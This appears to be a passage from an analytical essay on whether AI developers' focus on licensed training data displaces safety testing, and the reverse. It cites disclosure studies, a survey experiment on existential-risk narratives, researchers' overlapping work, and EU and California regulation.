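The index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, and Adobe declined to take part, so it covers few of the developers who advertise the origin of their data. These developers' own publications vary in what they report, but those on Comma, TypewriterLM, talkie and the Common Corpus models mostly report tests of ability.

Large commercial developers often publish more, as Reflection AI did for Beam. But Beam is a much larger model built by a company, whereas several of the permitted-text models are research projects with modest budgets. An untested model also does less damage if few people use it than if millions do.

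But size and budget can't be the whole explanation. Kocur tested a very small model for prejudice by reading some of its output, which costs almost nothing. The Apertus team, which had far more computing power, also tested for harm. Both Kocur and the Apertus team chose to look for harmful output.

Rich companies also skip harm tests or don't publish the results. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Google and Meta were among the nine that did not, although 12 of the 13 published tests of ability. Missing harm tests are therefore common among developers who don't claim to have licensed their data, so similar gaps among makers of permitted-text models are weak evidence that licensing displaced the tests.

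A fair comparison would match models trained on permitted text with ordinary models of similar size, budget and purpose, then count the harm tests published for each. Nobody seems to have done this. Any crowding out would more likely come from the cost of licences than from Fairly Trained's modest fees.

### Researchers, funders and public attention

Some critics make a similar argument about AI safety, saying that warnings about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from harms happening now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people. Those who read the warnings stayed concerned about present problems, and participants generally worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

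Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another, but argues that we should generally assume claims of such displacement are false.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about training data, mainly because a warning and a provenance claim have opposite purposes. A warning that AI is dangerous could easily make people more alert to other dangers also, whereas a claim that a model's data are clean is meant to reassure them and could make them worry less about other dangers.

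Worry is also easier to increase than money or time. Somebody can become more anxious about extinction without becoming less anxious about losing a job, but if a foundation with $5 million to give away spends more of it on tracing licences, it has less for testing chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion, so their results don't show how a foundation would divide its grants.

The available examples suggest that researchers often work on both data and behaviour. Stella Biderman co-wrote both *The Common Pile* and *Deep Ignorance*. Members of the Common Corpus team have published on toxicity in old books. Shayne Longpre, first author of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which tested toxicity filtering, also co-wrote the transparency index, which covers both data and risks.

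Work on data provenance can also supply material for work on behaviour. Two teams, for example, used the Common Pile's medical papers to test how robust their filters were. Both kinds of work need people who can search trillions of tokens, so a group that learns to search training data for copyrighted text can use the same skill to find instructions for making a nerve agent in that data.

These examples are too few to show whether work on data crowds out work on behaviour. Researchers who publish on both subjects are also easier to find than those who abandoned safety testing to work on licences. Biderman might have done more work on dangerous knowledge if the Common Pile had taken less time. Testing the claim would require following grants and staff over several years, perhaps comparing funders before and after the big copyright lawsuits. The comparison should cover both total funding and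 each subject's share, because a general increase in funding could hide a shift.

### Lawmakers

The claim that lawmakers regulate training data but neglect dangerous conduct is unsupported. The European Union and California have each regulated both, though other places may have acted differently.

Even though both sets of rules exist, legislators may have accepted weaker rules on conduct in return for rules on copyright. The record of amendments and negotiations would be the place to look for evidence of this. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they published more about matters such as how people may use their models. That pattern doesn't suggest that the code pushed companies towards data at the expense of conduct, but the companies that signed may already have been more open.

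Crowding out is more likely in enforcement. An official can check in an afternoon whether a company has published a summary of its training data, whereas finding out whether a model helps people make weapons takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. A regulator with few staff might therefore produce many decisions about paperwork and hardly any about conduct. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for only a few months, so its record is too short to judge.

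### Displacement in the opposite direction

A reputation for safe conduct could also distract people from how a company obtained its data. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to this pattern in the transparency index. Each disclosed 60% of the items on risks and 80% of the items on reducing them, but Anthropic disclosed only 25% of the items on acquiring data, and OpenAI only 8%. Neither disclosed any of the basic properties of its data, such as the amount or the mix of languages.

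The scores alone don't prove that one reputation shielded the other. Midjourney and xAI also disclosed nothing about how they acquired data, and they had no risk disclosures to distract anyone from that. If Wan and colleagues are right that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, some companies are silent about their data because people are paying attention to it. Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't prevent a costly settlement over pirated books.

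However, courts and authors have strong reasons to look into training data, while ordinary users have fewer. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 21 people. Twelve kept using an AI tool mainly because they thought its output was good; eight of them mentioned accuracy and four a lack of bias. Three participants who worked in content creation raised concerns about content theft.

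The experiments with photographs of faces fit this too. Most people overlooked an obvious racial pattern in the training data and judged the system by its results. People who miss a visible pattern are unlikely to ask about permission, which they can't see in the data. But those experiments tested whether people notice bias, so this form of displacement is also untested. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of the participants that a model had passed strict safety tests, then checking whether that group cared less about whether the authors had agreed.

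People would discover one of the two mistakes more easily than the other. If a school trusts a chatbot because its data were licensed, it may eventually see the chatbot give a pupil a dangerous answer, and can then stop using it. But a school that never asks about the data because the chatbot is polite and careful will probably see nothing wrong, since the people harmed are writers it will never meet.
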